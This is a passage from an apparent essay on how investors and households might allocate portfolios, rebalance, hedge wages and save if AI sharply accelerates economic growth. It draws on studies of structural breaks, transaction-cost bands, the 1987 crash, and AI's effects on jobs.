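There is good evidence that such breaks occur in the stock market. *Break Risk* lists several studies in which the relationship between dividends and later share returns changed over time. *Predictability of stock returns and asset allocation under structural breaks* (Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2011) found multiple breaks in models that predict returns from the dividend yield or short-term interest rates. Once the analysis allowed for both past and future breaks, a buy-and-hold investor with medium risk aversion held almost 100% in shares at short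 horizons but 10% at a five-year horizon.

A simpler example shows why the horizon matters so much. Stocks have an average excess return of 4% and a volatility of 20%, and the investor has a gamma of 4. Each year there is a 10% chance of a break, which draws a new average excess return from a bell curve centred on 4%. The investor chooses a fixed fraction of wealth to keep in stocks for the whole period. The table shows the approximate best fraction, using the earlier formula for an uncertain average return.

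| Horizon | No breaks | New averages scatter by 6 points | New averages scatter by 12 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 years | 25% | 22% | 16% |
| 30 years | 25% | 16% | 8% |

A break hardly matters over one year, because it is unlikely to happen and would have little time to do damage. About three breaks are likely over thirty years, and a bad new average could last for a decade. Pettenuzzo and Timmermann's result is much steeper because they also include the investor's uncertainty about past breaks and the current averages.

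The reduction applies to investors who can't change course. Someone who can sell after a bad break has less reason to make it, although measuring a new average return from returns alone takes decades. The wider distribution has the same weakness as the regimes, since the breaks in US records all happened while the economy was growing at a few per cent a year. An investor who wants to allow for faster growth has to widen it further by judgement.

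### Signals that arrive before output does

Other figures come out sooner than output, but each can move for reasons that have little to do with lasting growth.

| Signal | How soon it arrives | What can cause a false alarm | What can hide a real acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real bond yields | Every trading day | Heavy borrowing by governments or AI companies | Savers who fear displacement and buy bonds |
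| AI investment | Every quarter, in company accounts | Many companies making the same mistake, as with fibre-optic cables | Better software that needs less equipment |
| Electricity use | Within days | Weather, new factories, electric cars | More efficient chips |
| Capability forecasts | At any time | AI that improves while firms are slow to use it | Forecasters who expect too little |
| Productivity | Every quarter, about a month late | Recoveries after recessions | Growth in output that agencies measure badly |

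A signal's value depends on how much more often it appears in an acceleration than without one. Suppose an indicator has a 90% chance of sounding an alarm in the quarter when fast growth begins, and a 5% chance in any ordinary quarter. If fast growth has a 1% chance of beginning in a given quarter, an alarm raises that probability to only about 15%, because ordinary quarters are so much more common.

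Two such alarms together would raise the probability to 77% if they were independent. If both had the same cause, the second would add nothing and the probability would stay at 15%. Yields, AI investment and electricity use are related, since a company that borrows to build a data centre pushes up all three, even if no one ever finds a profitable use for the centre. Counting them as three separate pieces of evidence in late 2026 would therefore be a mistake.

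Productivity, or output per worker, is a good check on other signs of faster growth. If AI is transforming the economy, better systems should lead first to more investment, then to more electricity use, and then to higher productivity. A boom that ends in a crash could produce all of these except higher productivity. So far AI investment has soared, while productivity has risen by only 2.1% in a year. This fits both an acceleration that has barely begun and a building boom that will disappoint.

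No one can measure how often these signals would precede an acceleration, because there hasn't been one. The 90% in the example would have to be a guess. Early signals are therefore a good reason to revisit a forecast, but not to replace a whole portfolio at once.

### Acting on a probability

An investor can act before being certain by working out the best portfolio for each state and holding a mixture weighted by the states' probabilities. Shu and colleagues cite an earlier test by Nystrup and colleagues in which adjusting the holding of shares gradually as the probability changed did about as well as switching all at once.

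Under the Kelly rule, averaging the best portfolios for each state, weighted by the states' probabilities, gives exactly the right answer when the states differ only in their average returns. Suppose shares have 20% volatility in both states but return 4% more than cash in one and the same as cash in the other. The best portfolio is 100% shares in the first state and no shares in the second. If the bad state has a 39% probability, the investor should hold 61% in shares.

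It can go badly wrong when the states differ in volatility. The more reliable method is to blend the average returns and the variances first, and then calculate one portfolio from them. Boukardagha does this every day, weighting each state's averages and variances by its current probability. For a Kelly investor choosing between shares and cash, the best holding becomes

f = (blended average excess return) / (blended variance)

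The table uses the earlier case in which the variance of shares rises tenfold in fast growth while their average excess return stays at 4%, so the best holding drops from 100% to 10%. Its probabilities come from the three readings of 2%.

| Probability of fast growth | Mixture of the two portfolios | Expected growth above cash | Holding from blended inputs | Expected growth above cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
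| 7% | 94% | 0.9% | 61% | 1.2% |
| 39% | 65% | −1.2% | 22% | 0.4% |
| 83% | 25% | −0.1% | 12% | 0.2% |

The mixture holds too much because it weights the two portfolios only by their probabilities, even though an oversized bet does far more damage in the volatile state. Blending the inputs accounts for this, and a 7% chance of fast growth is then enough to cut the holding by more than a third.

Acting early costs little in this example. If fast growth has begun, an investor who keeps everything in shares until the third reading, ten months later, typically falls 12.5% behind cash, while one who adjusts to the blended holding after each reading falls 5.5% behind. If the readings were a fluke and growth was ordinary all along, the second investor gives up about 0.4% of their wealth over the same ten months, before trading costs and taxes.

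That comparison depends on which kind of acceleration arrives. If average returns and variance both rose tenfold, the best holding would stay at 100%. Investors can at least detect a rise in volatility quickly. If yearly volatility jumped from 20% to 63%, they could estimate the new level to within about 10 percentage points from a month of daily prices, long before the first output figure was published.

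Blending can also produce dangerous portfolios. If the average excess return rose tenfold, to 40%, and nothing else changed, the best holding in fast growth would be ten times the investor's wealth. With a 39% probability of fast growth, the blended holding would be about 4.5 times their wealth, and a sudden fall of 22% would wipe them out. Borrowing that much would be reckless, because the 40% return is an assumption.

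The blended formula also assumes that investors can keep adjusting their portfolios. Someone who can trade only once a year faces extra risk from not knowing which state the economy is in. If the average excess return is 4% in one state and 40% in the other, and the higher-return state has a 39% chance, this uncertainty adds about 0.03 to the variance of a year's return. The variance in an ordinary year is 0.04.

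Gradual adjustment works worst for an asset whose price jumps as soon as people believe growth is accelerating. The asset in the previous section gains 500% in an acceleration and loses half its value otherwise. An investor who maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth and relies on the output filter would hold none of it after the first reading, when the estimated chance of an acceleration is 7%, and would want 66% of their wealth in it after the second, when the chance is 39%. But other investors can see the same statistics, and once the price reflects a 39% chance, the asset is no longer a bargain and only people who bought it when the odds looked poor will have made the gain.

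## Rebalancing when markets move faster

As prices move, a portfolio soon drifts from the mix of shares and other assets the investor chose. Rebalancing means trading to restore that mix. It usually requires selling whatever has done best, which limits losses if the rise was a bubble but gives up gains if it lasts.

### Three rules for responding to price changes

Perold and Sharpe (1995), in *Dynamic Strategies for Asset Allocation*, an article first published in 1988, describe three basic rules with one formula:

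money in shares = k × (wealth − floor)

An investor who buys and never trades has a k of 1 and a floor equal to the cash they started with. An investor who always rebalances to 60% in shares has a k of 0.6 and no floor. The third rule sets a k above 1 and a floor below which wealth should not fall, so the investor buys shares as prices rise and sells them as prices fall.

Suppose each investor has $100 and shares fall by 10%. The 60% investor's shares drop from $60 to $54, so they buy $2.40 more to get back to 60% of their remaining $94. An investor with a floor of $75 and a k of 2 starts with $50 in shares and has $95 after the fall. The formula now gives $40 in shares, so they sell $5. In general, an investor sells k − 1 dollars of shares for each dollar lost on them. With a k of 0.6, the result is negative, so the investor buys 40 cents' worth.

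The table shows what $100 becomes under each rule. All three investors start with half in shares and half in cash that earns nothing. They can trade after each price move but can't borrow. A 25% rise and a 20% fall cancel exactly.

| What shares do | Never trade | Return to half | Floor of $75, k of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise 25% six times | $241 | $203 | $311 |
| Fall 20% six times | $63 | $53 | $76 |
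| Rise 25%, then fall 20%, three times over | $100 | $104 | $93 |
| Rise 25% six times, then fall 20% six times | $100 | $108 | $94 |
| Rise 25% six times, then lose all the gains in a day | $100 | $128 | $82 |
| Fall 60% in a day, then recover fully | $100 | $123 | $70 |

Rebalancing the winners to half the portfolio leaves an investor $38 poorer than never trading if the boom lasts, and $8 to $28 richer if it doesn't. An investor who wants to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth does better by never trading if the boom has more than a 30% chance of lasting and the only alternative is a slow decline. If the only alternative is a one-day crash, the chance must be above 59%.

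Perold and Sharpe's floor rule does best in a long rise or a long fall and worst when prices swing back and forth. It also fails if shares fall by more than 1/k before the investor can trade. With a k of 2, that limit is 50%. The fall in the last row exceeds it, so the investor drops below the floor, sells everything and misses the recovery. Investors can also undo the protection by accident if they keep resetting the floor as their wealth changes. With a k of 2 and a floor always reset to 80% of current wealth, they always hold 40% in shares, which is the fixed-mix rule.

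*Long-Run Risk of Dynamic Asset Allocation Strategies* (Howe and Pope, 2014) tested the three rules on resampled market returns and found that never trading was less risky than a fixed mix in only a few cases. This is probably because shares usually outgrow cash and come to dominate the portfolio, even though the original cash is still there. In the first row of the table, the untouched portfolio is 79% shares by the end.

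Merton's formula gives a fixed mix of assets as long as expected returns, volatility and the investor's risk aversion stay the same. A rise in stock prices doesn't by itself make another rise more likely. An investor who becomes more confident that growth is accelerating should therefore raise the target share of stocks and rebalance to it. If the portfolio is left to drift, its mix changes with market prices, which may have risen because of higher profits or because of enthusiasm.

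### How far an untouched portfolio drifts

Suppose an investor puts half their money in shares and half in cash and does not rebalance. In the standard example, with an average excess return of 4% and a volatility of 20%, shares make up between 45.5% and 55.5% of the portfolio a year later in about two cases out of three. If everything happens ten times faster, the range is 39% to 70%.

| Time without trading | Ordinary speed | Ten times faster |
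|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 49–51% | 46–55% |
| 1 year | 45.5–55.5% | 39–70% |
| 10 years | 39–70% | 50–98% |

An investor who rebalances once a year would have to do it every five weeks to keep the drift the same.

The cost of drifting from the target rises much faster than the drift itself. An investor with a gamma of 2 does best with half their wealth in shares at either speed. The yearly cost of being off target is the earlier formula for lost growth multiplied by gamma. At ordinary speed, holding 55.5% in shares is as bad as losing about 0.01% of wealth a year, which is too little to notice. In the faster market, holding 70% is as bad as losing 1.6% a year.

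### How much drift to tolerate

Trading costs money, so the best policy is to leave the portfolio alone inside a band around the target and trade only at its edges. Gerhold, Guasoni and colleagues (2011), in *Transaction Costs, Trading Volume, and the Liquidity Premium*, derive the width of this band for an investor with a long horizon. If costs are small, the distance from the target to either edge is approximately

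(3 × c × w² × (1 − w)² / (4 × gamma))^(1/3)

where w is the target proportion in shares and c is the gap between the buying and selling prices, as a fraction of the price. When the portfolio reaches an edge, the investor trades just enough to stay inside the band and doesn't go all the way back to the target. The table uses a target of 50% and a gamma of 2.

| Gap between prices | Band | Average time to drift from target to edge | Same, ten times faster | Wealth traded per year | Same, ten times faster |
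|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 48.7–51.3% | 26 days | 3 days | 9% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 47.1–52.9% | 4 months | 12 days | 4% | 44% |
| 1% | 43.8–56.2% | 18 months | 8 weeks | 2% | 20% |

Because of the cube root, a trading cost ten times as high only about doubles the width of the band. The formula doesn't include the speed of the market. In a faster market, being off target does more harm each year, but the investor also reaches the edges of the band more often and pays more to trade, and the two effects grow in proportion and cancel. Gerhold and colleagues show that speed doesn't affect the band in their exact solution either. The band depends on the ratio of average excess return to variance, which doesn't change when both rise tenfold, while the amount of trading grows with the variance.

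*Portfolio Optimization under Transaction Costs with Recursive Preferences* (2024) finds the same cube-root rule for a broader class of investors. *Asymptotics for Fixed Transaction Costs* (2013) finds that if each trade has a fixed fee instead, the width follows a fourth-root rule and the investor makes a few large trades.

The band could still change in a real acceleration. Gerhold and colleagues note that the gap between buying and selling prices widened substantially in late 2008, and a wider gap means a wider band. The target in the example would also drop from 50% to 5% if the variance of shares rose tenfold and nothing else changed, and an investor who stuck to the old band would then hold about ten times too much in shares. *A Primer on Portfolio Choice with Small Transaction Costs* (2016) shows that when expected returns and risk keep changing, the best width also depends on how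 strongly the target responds to them.

Investors who borrow have to trade much more. With a price gap of 0.1%, an investor whose target holding is twice their wealth trades 44% of their wealth a year at ordinary speed, ten times as much as the half-and-half investor. In the faster market, they trade more than four times their wealth a year.

### Capital gains tax

For a household with large gains outside a retirement account, tax usually matters far more than trading costs. Someone who bought shares for $50 and sells them for $100 owes $10 if the tax rate is 20%. They would owe that tax whenever they sold, but paying it now means losing the growth on the $10. If they would otherwise sell in ten years and every investment earns 6% a year, selling now reduces their final wealth by about 4%. If those ten years instead bring as much growth as a century at 6%, the loss is about 10%, so a lasting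 acceleration makes it more valuable to delay the tax.

The tax also makes a portfolio less risky than it looks, because the government takes part of any later gain and bears part of any later loss. Suppose a $100 portfolio contains $70 of shares that cost $30, and gains are taxed at 20%. After the tax due on a sale, the portfolio is worth $92. A 10% move in share prices changes that by $5.60, or 6.1%, as if 61% of the portfolio were in shares. The household is therefore closer to a 50% target than it seems and has less reason to sell.

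Investors can often rebalance without selling by putting new savings and dividends into whatever is below target. This works poorly for older investors, who save little compared with what they own, and in fast markets, where a year's drift could be larger than a year's savings. Tax holding periods are another problem. In the United States, the lower tax rate on gains applies only to assets held for more than a year, and prices could change as much in that year as they now do in a decade.

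### Selling when volatility rises

Another approach is to adjust the target itself, holding less in shares when markets are volatile. *Volatility-Managed Portfolios* (Moreira and Muir, 2017) tests a rule that sets the holding each month in inverse proportion to the previous month's variance, so it falls to a quarter if volatility doubles. On US shares from 1926 to 2015, $1 grew to about $20,000 under this rule, against $4,000 for buying and holding, with the same overall volatility. The rule worked because volatile months tend to follow volatile months, while average returns after them were not much higher than after calm ones. An investor following it would have sold almost everything in autumn 2008 and bought back in as markets calmed.

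Later studies are much less favourable. Cederburg, O'Doherty and colleagues (2020), in *On the performance of volatility-managed portfolios*, tested the method on 103 ways of picking shares. The managed versions had a higher Sharpe ratio in 53 cases and a lower one in 50. Moreira and Muir's largest gains come from combining the managed and ordinary portfolios in the best proportions, which investors could know only afterwards. When Cederburg and colleagues estimated the proportions from earlier data alone, the combination did worse than the ordinary portfolio in 72 of the 103 cases. For the whole US market, its Sharpe ratio was 0.42, compared with 0.46 without volatility management. Cederburg and colleagues attribute the poor results to structural breaks, which made past data a poor guide to the right proportions.

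Trading costs are another problem, although DeMiguel, Martín-Utrera and Uppal (2022), in *A Multifactor Perspective on Volatility-Managed Portfolios*, report that a version combining several investment strategies still does better after costs. *Memory, Roughness, and Information Persistence in Financial Markets* (2026) finds a Sharpe ratio of 0.73 both with and without volatility management. The managed portfolio earned 9.3% a year instead of 10.9%, but was less volatile and lost less in 2008 and 2020. Volatility targeting is therefore easier to justify as protection against crashes than as a way to earn more.

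Cutting shares when volatility rises could go badly wrong in a growth acceleration. If the variance of shares rises tenfold, an investor who was fully in shares would cut the holding to 10%. If average returns haven't risen, this is the right choice and saves about 16 percentage points of growth a year. But if average returns have also risen tenfold, the investor earns only 3.8% a year above cash instead of 20%, an equally large loss. The cut helps only if the new average return above cash is below 22% a year, and investors have no quick way to measure that return.

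### Assets that can't be sold

All these rules assume that investors can trade when they want to. Owners of houses, private companies and private funds often have to wait for a buyer, without knowing how long it will take. *Portfolio Choice with Illiquid Assets* (Ang, Papanikolaou and Westerfield, 2013) models an investor with a gamma of 6 who owns cash, ordinary shares and an asset that trades only when a buyer happens to appear, on average once a year. The asset has the same average return and volatility as the shares.

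The investor would put 60% of their wealth in the asset if it were easy to sell, but because it isn't, the best target is 37%. The actual holding drifts between 30% and 65%, and is above the target on average because the investor pays their bills from the rest of the portfolio. If buyers appear only every four years on average, the holding varies about twice as much.

Ang and colleagues find that being away from the target allocation matters little by itself. In a version of their model where the investor has no spending needs, illiquidity has almost no effect. The danger is running out of money to pay bills while still owning valuable assets that can't be sold quickly, as some universities nearly did in 2008. The investor in the model therefore never borrows to buy the illiquid asset. Illiquidity also does much less harm if the investor can trade on fixed dates instead of waiting for a buyer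 to appear at an unknown time. For assets that are normally easy to sell but become hard to sell about once a decade, an investor would give up 2% of their wealth to be protected against these freezes.

Jansen and Werker (2021) also separate the cost of a poor mix of assets from the cost of being unable to spend the money, and cite earlier research showing that the first is generally small. That may not hold if markets speed up but sales of private assets don't. If a private fund behaved like shares in a market ten times faster, someone who put half their money in it for ten years and kept the rest in cash would typically end up with between 50% and 98% of their wealth in the fund. Most of that range reflects strong growth in the fund, but the investor can't take profits or use the gains to pay bills until the ten years are over.

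### How a selling rule made the 1987 crash worse

The floor rule had its biggest test in October 1987. Institutions were using a version of it called portfolio insurance, in which computer models calculated how much to hold in shares at each price level, which meant selling as prices fell. Most institutions using it traded stock index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because these were cheaper to trade than shares. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) describes what happened.

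Share prices fell more than 9% in the week ending Friday 16 October, after news of a large trade deficit and of a plan in Congress to end tax benefits for takeovers. By the end of the week the insurers had sold less than their models required. Some other institutions guessed this and sold first.

On Monday morning there were so many sell orders that shares making up 30% of the S&P 500's value still hadn't opened for trading by 10:00. Futures did open, and fell sharply. Traders who profit from price gaps between the two markets then sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. As share prices dropped, the insurers' models required more sales. One institution sold $1.1 billion of shares in thirteen blocks. By the close, the S&P 500 had lost about 20% and its futures 29%.

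Other parts of the financial system made it worse. Brokers and exchanges demanded about ten times the usual amount of extra collateral from investors who had lost money on futures, and the exchange's clearing house collected from the losers before paying the winners. Rumours that the New York Stock Exchange might close led traders to sell while they still could. On Tuesday the Federal Reserve promised to supply cash to the financial system and pressed banks to keep lending to brokers.

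Regulators disagreed about how much of this was due to portfolio insurance. Portfolio insurers made about 40% of futures sales on the Monday, excluding sales by market makers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission thought they had concentrated and sped up the selling and scared off buyers. The acting head of the futures regulator said trading records did not fit the theory of a downward spiral. In a survey by Robert Shiller soon afterwards, many investors said they had reacted to the price falls and not to any particular news, so a spiral could have formed even without computer models. Portfolio insurance probably deepened a fall that had other causes.

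The crash also showed how unreliable a floor is. An insurer with a k of 4 has to sell $3 of shares for every $1 lost, and its portfolio falls below the floor if prices drop more than 25% before the sale. Futures fell more than 25% in one day during the crash.

### When many funds trade at once

Funds that return to a fixed mix buy shares after prices fall, whereas portfolio insurers sell. Pension funds, target-date retirement funds and similar investors may now hold more than $20 trillion under such rules, according to *The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing* (Harvey, Mazzoleni and Melone, 2025). The paper cites evidence that target-date funds helped to steady US share prices during the pandemic.

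But trading in the same direction on predictable dates costs funds money. Harvey and colleagues used daily prices from 1997 to 2023 to estimate when a typical fund with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds would need to trade. When shares had outgrown bonds by an unusual amount, share prices were about 0.17% lower the next day than they otherwise would have been, and almost fully recovered within two weeks. The effect was strongest near the ends of months and quarters. They estimate that rebalancing this way costs the funds about $16 billion a year, partly because other traders can see the sales coming and sell first. In their calculations, choosing rebalancing dates at random removes most of the cost.

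If markets sped up and funds still rebalanced monthly, their trades would be much larger. At ordinary speed, share prices move by about 6% in a typical month. If bond prices stayed the same, funds holding $20 trillion, with 60% in shares, would then have to trade about $280 billion to get back to target. At ten times the speed, a typical month's move would be 18%, and the trades would be worth almost $900 billion. In practice, the funds don't all trade on the same day, and many would probably trade more often.

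Perold and Sharpe point out that the most popular rule tends to subsidise the least popular one, because every buyer needs a seller. If most investors sell after prices rise, prices may be slow to reach fair value, and the people who buy from them gain. If growth really does accelerate, funds that sell their winners on schedule could therefore keep AI shares below fair value for longer and pass some of the gains to more patient owners. If most investors sell after prices fall, there are too few buyers, and markets become more volatile.

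Volatility-targeting funds sell more in a crash because prices become more volatile. Automated traders could make prices fall further if many of them use similar models and the same data, because they might all sell within minutes. The pension funds that would normally buy may not trade until the end of the month, and by then investors who borrowed could already have had to sell. A fund that checks its rebalancing band every day and spreads its trades over randomly chosen days would buy while prices were low and would be harder for others to trade against.

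## How households can protect wages, savings and homes

Rebalancing rules cover only the assets a household can trade. But for most people, the largest part of their wealth is their future pay, according to the Dutch study *Measuring risk capacity based on lifetime earnings and total wealth portfolios*. Economists call the present value of that pay human capital. Nobody can sell it, and AI could change its value more than that of any share fund.

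### Wages as part of the portfolio

Someone who will earn $51,000 a year for the next 25 years has human capital of about $800,000 at a real interest rate of 4%. If the pay is as dependable as the payments on a bond, this worker in effect already owns $800,000 of bonds. Zvi Bodie, Robert Merton and William Samuelson showed in 1992 that such a worker should put more of their savings in shares than a retired person with the same taste for risk. The worker can also work longer if the shares do badly.

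Suppose a household with this human capital has saved $200,000 and has a gamma of 4. In the standard example, Merton's formula puts 25% of wealth in shares. For this household, 25% of its $1 million total wealth is $250,000, which is more than it has saved, so it should keep all its savings in shares. By age 60 it might have $800,000 saved and $200,000 of pay still to come, so the same $250,000 would be only 31% of its savings.

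João Cocco, Francisco Gomes and Pascal Maenhout solved a more realistic version in 2005, with uncertain pay and limits on borrowing, and found that the best proportion to hold in shares still falls with age. Investors in their model lost a lot by ignoring their pay. They lost about a tenth as much by ignoring only the risk in their pay, unless a disastrous loss of income was possible, as it is for someone whose job AI might replace.

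The advice can also reverse if pay falls when shares do. Let f be the best proportion for someone without a job, 25% here, and let b be the percentage by which lifetime pay falls when shares fall by 1%. The best proportion of savings to hold in shares is then

f + (f − b) × (human capital / savings)

For the household with $200,000 saved, this is 125% if b is zero, 85% if b is 0.1 and only 5% if b is 0.3. Luca Benzoni, Pierre Collin-Dufresne and Robert Goldstein argued in 2007 that wages follow company dividends over long periods, and that young workers should therefore bet against shares. Real households do neither, and *Labor Market Uncertainty and Portfolio Choice Puzzles* reports that the proportion they hold in shares rises slightly with age. It attributes young people's caution to frequent job changes, the risk of unemployment and not knowing where their careers will lead.

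If AI speeds up growth but the gains are concentrated, wages would fall while the shares of some AI companies rose sharply, which is a reason to own those shares. If an AI boom ended in a crash, the shares would fall but most jobs would survive. Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about diversification* (2026) notes that AI risk now affects both people's portfolios and their earning power, and that the two effects may partly offset each other.

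### Hedging a job with AI shares

Suppose much faster growth would halve the value of the household's future wages, a loss of $400,000, and triple the price of AI shares. Each dollar in AI shares would gain $2, so fully hedging the loss would take $200,000, which is all of the household's savings. If AI shares instead fall by 60% and the household keeps its wages, it loses $120,000.

A partial hedge balances these two outcomes. If the household puts x dollars in AI shares and the rest in cash, its total wealth is $600,000 + 2x after displacement and $1,000,000 − 0.6x after a crash. The best x is the one at which another dollar would help as much in the first case as it would hurt in the second. That happens when

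(wealth after a crash / wealth after displacement)^gamma = 0.3 × k

where k is how many times as likely a crash is as displacement, and 0.3 is the 60-cent loss divided by the $2 gain. Futures in which AI shares merely match cash don't affect the answer, because the size of the holding makes no difference in them. The last column is for a household whose pay would survive an acceleration.

| How likely a crash is, compared with displacement | Gamma 2, job at risk | Gamma 4, job at risk | Gamma 4, job safe |
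|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | $0 | $16,000 | $0 |
| 10 times | $0 | $65,000 | $0 |
| 5 times | $87,000 | $119,000 | $0 |
| 3 times | $172,000 | $163,000 | $10,000 |

At odds of five to one against displacement, AI shares lose money on average, so the cautious household with the safe job holds none. The equally cautious household with the vulnerable job puts more than half its savings in them as insurance, accepting an expected loss. If displacement comes, its $119,000 of shares offsets about $240,000 of the $400,000 loss. If AI shares crash, the household loses about $72,000 on them.

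The results depend heavily on whether listed companies share in the gains. If AI shares rose by only 50% in an acceleration, the $119,000 would drop to $44,000, and if private companies took all the gains, the right hedge would be zero. One contributor to a 2023 forum thread, *What is your financial portfolio?*, declined to shift investments because they doubted that fast growth would raise the value of shares the public can buy. Other households buying AI shares as a hedge may also have driven up the price already, as in Chen's model.

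Many households already own some of the hedge without having chosen it. The ten largest mutual funds in American workplace retirement accounts hold an average of 38% of their assets in technology and communication companies, according to Morningstar data cited by Fortune (2026) in April. A household with $200,000 in such funds would have $76,000 in those companies, which is more than the table's figure for odds of ten to one, although not all of the companies would gain from AI. Baron (2026) adds in *AI Giants May Soon Enter Your Retirement Portfolio. Should You Worry?* that share listings by OpenAI and Anthropic could put those companies into ordinary retirement funds. A household that already owns a broad share fund therefore needs a strong reason to buy more AI shares.

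### Whose pay is most at risk

A hedge is most practical for people in mid-career. A 25-year-old with future pay worth $1.2 million and $20,000 in savings would need $300,000 of AI shares to offset losing half of that pay. A 60-year-old with future pay worth $200,000 and $800,000 in savings would need only $50,000.

AI seems to have affected young workers most so far. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records for millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. The gap came mainly from reduced hiring rather than more layoffs, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

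Older workers risk having their careers cut short. The Center for Retirement Research's *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?* finds that workers aged 55 and over in jobs highly exposed to AI, such as programming and accounting, have left work more often since ChatGPT appeared. Many of them still leave less often than people in physical jobs. A worker who plans to retire at 67 but has to stop at 62 loses five years of pay and must fund five more years of retirement.

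Exposure to AI doesn't always mean lower pay, however. Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, in *Labor, Despite AI*, matched US tax records on wages to company surveys from 2022 and 2023 and found that exposed workers gained relative to others. To separate exposure from vulnerability, Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, count the workers who hold highly exposed jobs and would also find it hard to adapt. They find 6.1 million Americans in this group, 4.2% of the workforce in their sample, mostly in clerical or administrative work. These workers have the most reason to hedge, but many probably have little money to do it with.

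Employees of technology companies have the opposite problem, since their pay, bonuses and career prospects may depend on the same boom as their company shares. Fortune warns that such a worker's job and portfolio could collapse together. Suppose an employee of an AI company would lose half their human capital in an acceleration, as before, but would also lose a quarter of it in a crash. At odds of five to one and a gamma of 4, their best holding of AI shares falls from $119,000 to $48,000. At odds of ten to one, it is $3,000.

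A single company's shares are also a worse investment than an index. If they have a volatility of 50% and the same 4% average excess return as the market, someone who holds nothing else typically falls behind cash by 8.5% a year. The United States usually taxes shares granted as pay as ordinary income when the employee gains full ownership, so selling them straight away adds little tax. Employees who have held their shares for years may owe much more, but those whose shares have risen twentyfold, as some have, can pay the tax and still have plenty left to diversify.

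### Whether saving for retirement will still matter

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, argues that most of this planning is unnecessary because he expects AI and robots to end scarcity. In January 2026 he told a podcast that people shouldn't worry about saving for retirement in ten or twenty years because "it won't matter" (Fortune, 2026). Rogelberg (2026) reported in June that Musk was still predicting money would one day be irrelevant as SpaceX prepared the share listing that made him the world's first trillionaire.

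In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, Schrager (2026) expects AI to make Americans richer and owns an index fund for that reason, but argues that AI can't suspend the basic laws of economics. To weigh Musk's claim without settling that argument, a household can ask how much an extra dollar of savings would help in each future. Under the risk-aversion formula with a gamma of 2, a dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who can spend twice as much. In the table, a dollar in a future without transformative AI counts as 1.

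| Future | Spending in retirement, compared with no change | Example probability | Value of an extra dollar, gamma 2 | Gamma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance for everyone | 10 times | 60% | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Displacement without transfers | Half | 10% | 4 | 16 |
| No change | Same | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Extinction | None | 10% | 0 | 0 |

In this example, Musk's future is by far the most likely, and there is a 70% chance that savings will be almost useless. Savings are still worth 0.61 on average to someone with a gamma of 2, and two-thirds of that value comes from the 10% chance of displacement. For someone with a gamma of 4, the average is 1.8, so the prospect of AI gives that person a reason to save more.

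The argument weakens if the displacement might also wipe out savings. In *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI* (Eden, Kreutter and Mowshowitz, 2023), a discussion among three people with backgrounds in finance, Mowshowitz points out that old wealth could become meaningless after a revolution or under confiscatory taxes. If savings had an even chance of becoming worthless in the displacement future, the averages would fall to 0.41 and 1.0, and the more cautious saver should then save as much as if AI didn't exist.

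Musk's advice suits someone who is nearly certain of abundance. With a 99% chance of abundance and a 1% chance of displacement, savings are worth only 0.05 at a gamma of 2, and it makes sense to spend much more today. For anyone less sure, saving too little could do much more harm than saving too much. A household that saves $5,000 a year for twenty years at a real return of 4% ends up with about $149,000. If abundance arrives, it has given up $5,000 of spending a year unnecessarily. If wages collapse instead, it has almost three years of its old income, while a household that followed Musk's advice has no savings.

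### What transfers could change

The worst row of the table assumes that governments do nothing, and Chen also calculates how much they would need to do. In one example, AI multiplies total consumption by ten but cuts the typical household's share of it to a twentieth of what it was, so the household spends half as much as before. A 30% tax on AI owners' consumption, paid out to households, would raise the household's spending to 3.5 times its old level, even though the model assumes that 27% of the money is wasted.

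By the same formula, a tax of just under 4% would restore the household's old standard of living. For the smaller jump in AI productivity that Chen used to price AI shares, the tax would need to be about 23%. Transfers are therefore easier to afford when growth is faster, and a slower acceleration could leave workers worse off for longer.

The model shows that a government could pay for such transfers but gives no reason to think it would. If a household puts the chance of transfers at 80%, the probability of the displacement row falls to a fifth of its original value. In the example above, that moves 8 percentage points to a harmless future, and the average value of savings at a gamma of 4 falls from 1.8 to about 0.5. Expectations about politics can therefore matter as much for saving as expectations about technology.

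Owning shares is the other protection. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models an economy in which households can lose wages to automation but gain as owners. In the model, low-skilled households with some wealth are partly insulated. Automation lowers total household consumption when few people own the gains, workers struggle to retrain and old equipment becomes obsolete. It raises consumption when ownership is broader, less equipment becomes obsolete and productivity gains are larger. Bayraktar places the United States near the boundary between these two outcomes, using rough stand-ins for several of the model's quantities.

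### Cash, mortgages, homes and annuities

**Cash** has to come before any hedge, because a household that loses its income can't pay current bills with future earnings. The right amount depends on how long it takes to find work. If an unemployed person has a 25% chance of finding a job each month, savings that cover eight months of spending will last long enough in about nine cases out of ten. If the chance drops to 15%, the household needs fourteen months of savings for about the same protection. For a household that spends $4,000 a month, that raises the reserve from $32,000 to $56,000, before counting any unemployment benefits.

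Ahn and Carollo (2026) found that since large language models appeared, rates of finding and switching jobs have fallen more for workers highly exposed to AI than for others. Short-term deposits and treasury bills best suit a reserve against job loss, because their interest adjusts if rates rise. Only 63% of Americans could cover a $400 emergency with cash or its equivalent in 2025, according to a Federal Reserve survey reported by investingLive (2026).

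**A fixed-rate mortgage** is the reverse of owning a long-term bond, since the household owes fixed payments instead of receiving them. A thirty-year loan of $300,000 at 7% costs $1,996 a month. If mortgage rates rose to 11%, roughly the increase implied by Chow and colleagues' estimate for growth of 10%, the remaining payments would be worth $210,000. The household would gain the $90,000 difference by earning more on its savings while still paying 7% on its debt. If rates fell, American borrowers could usually refinance.

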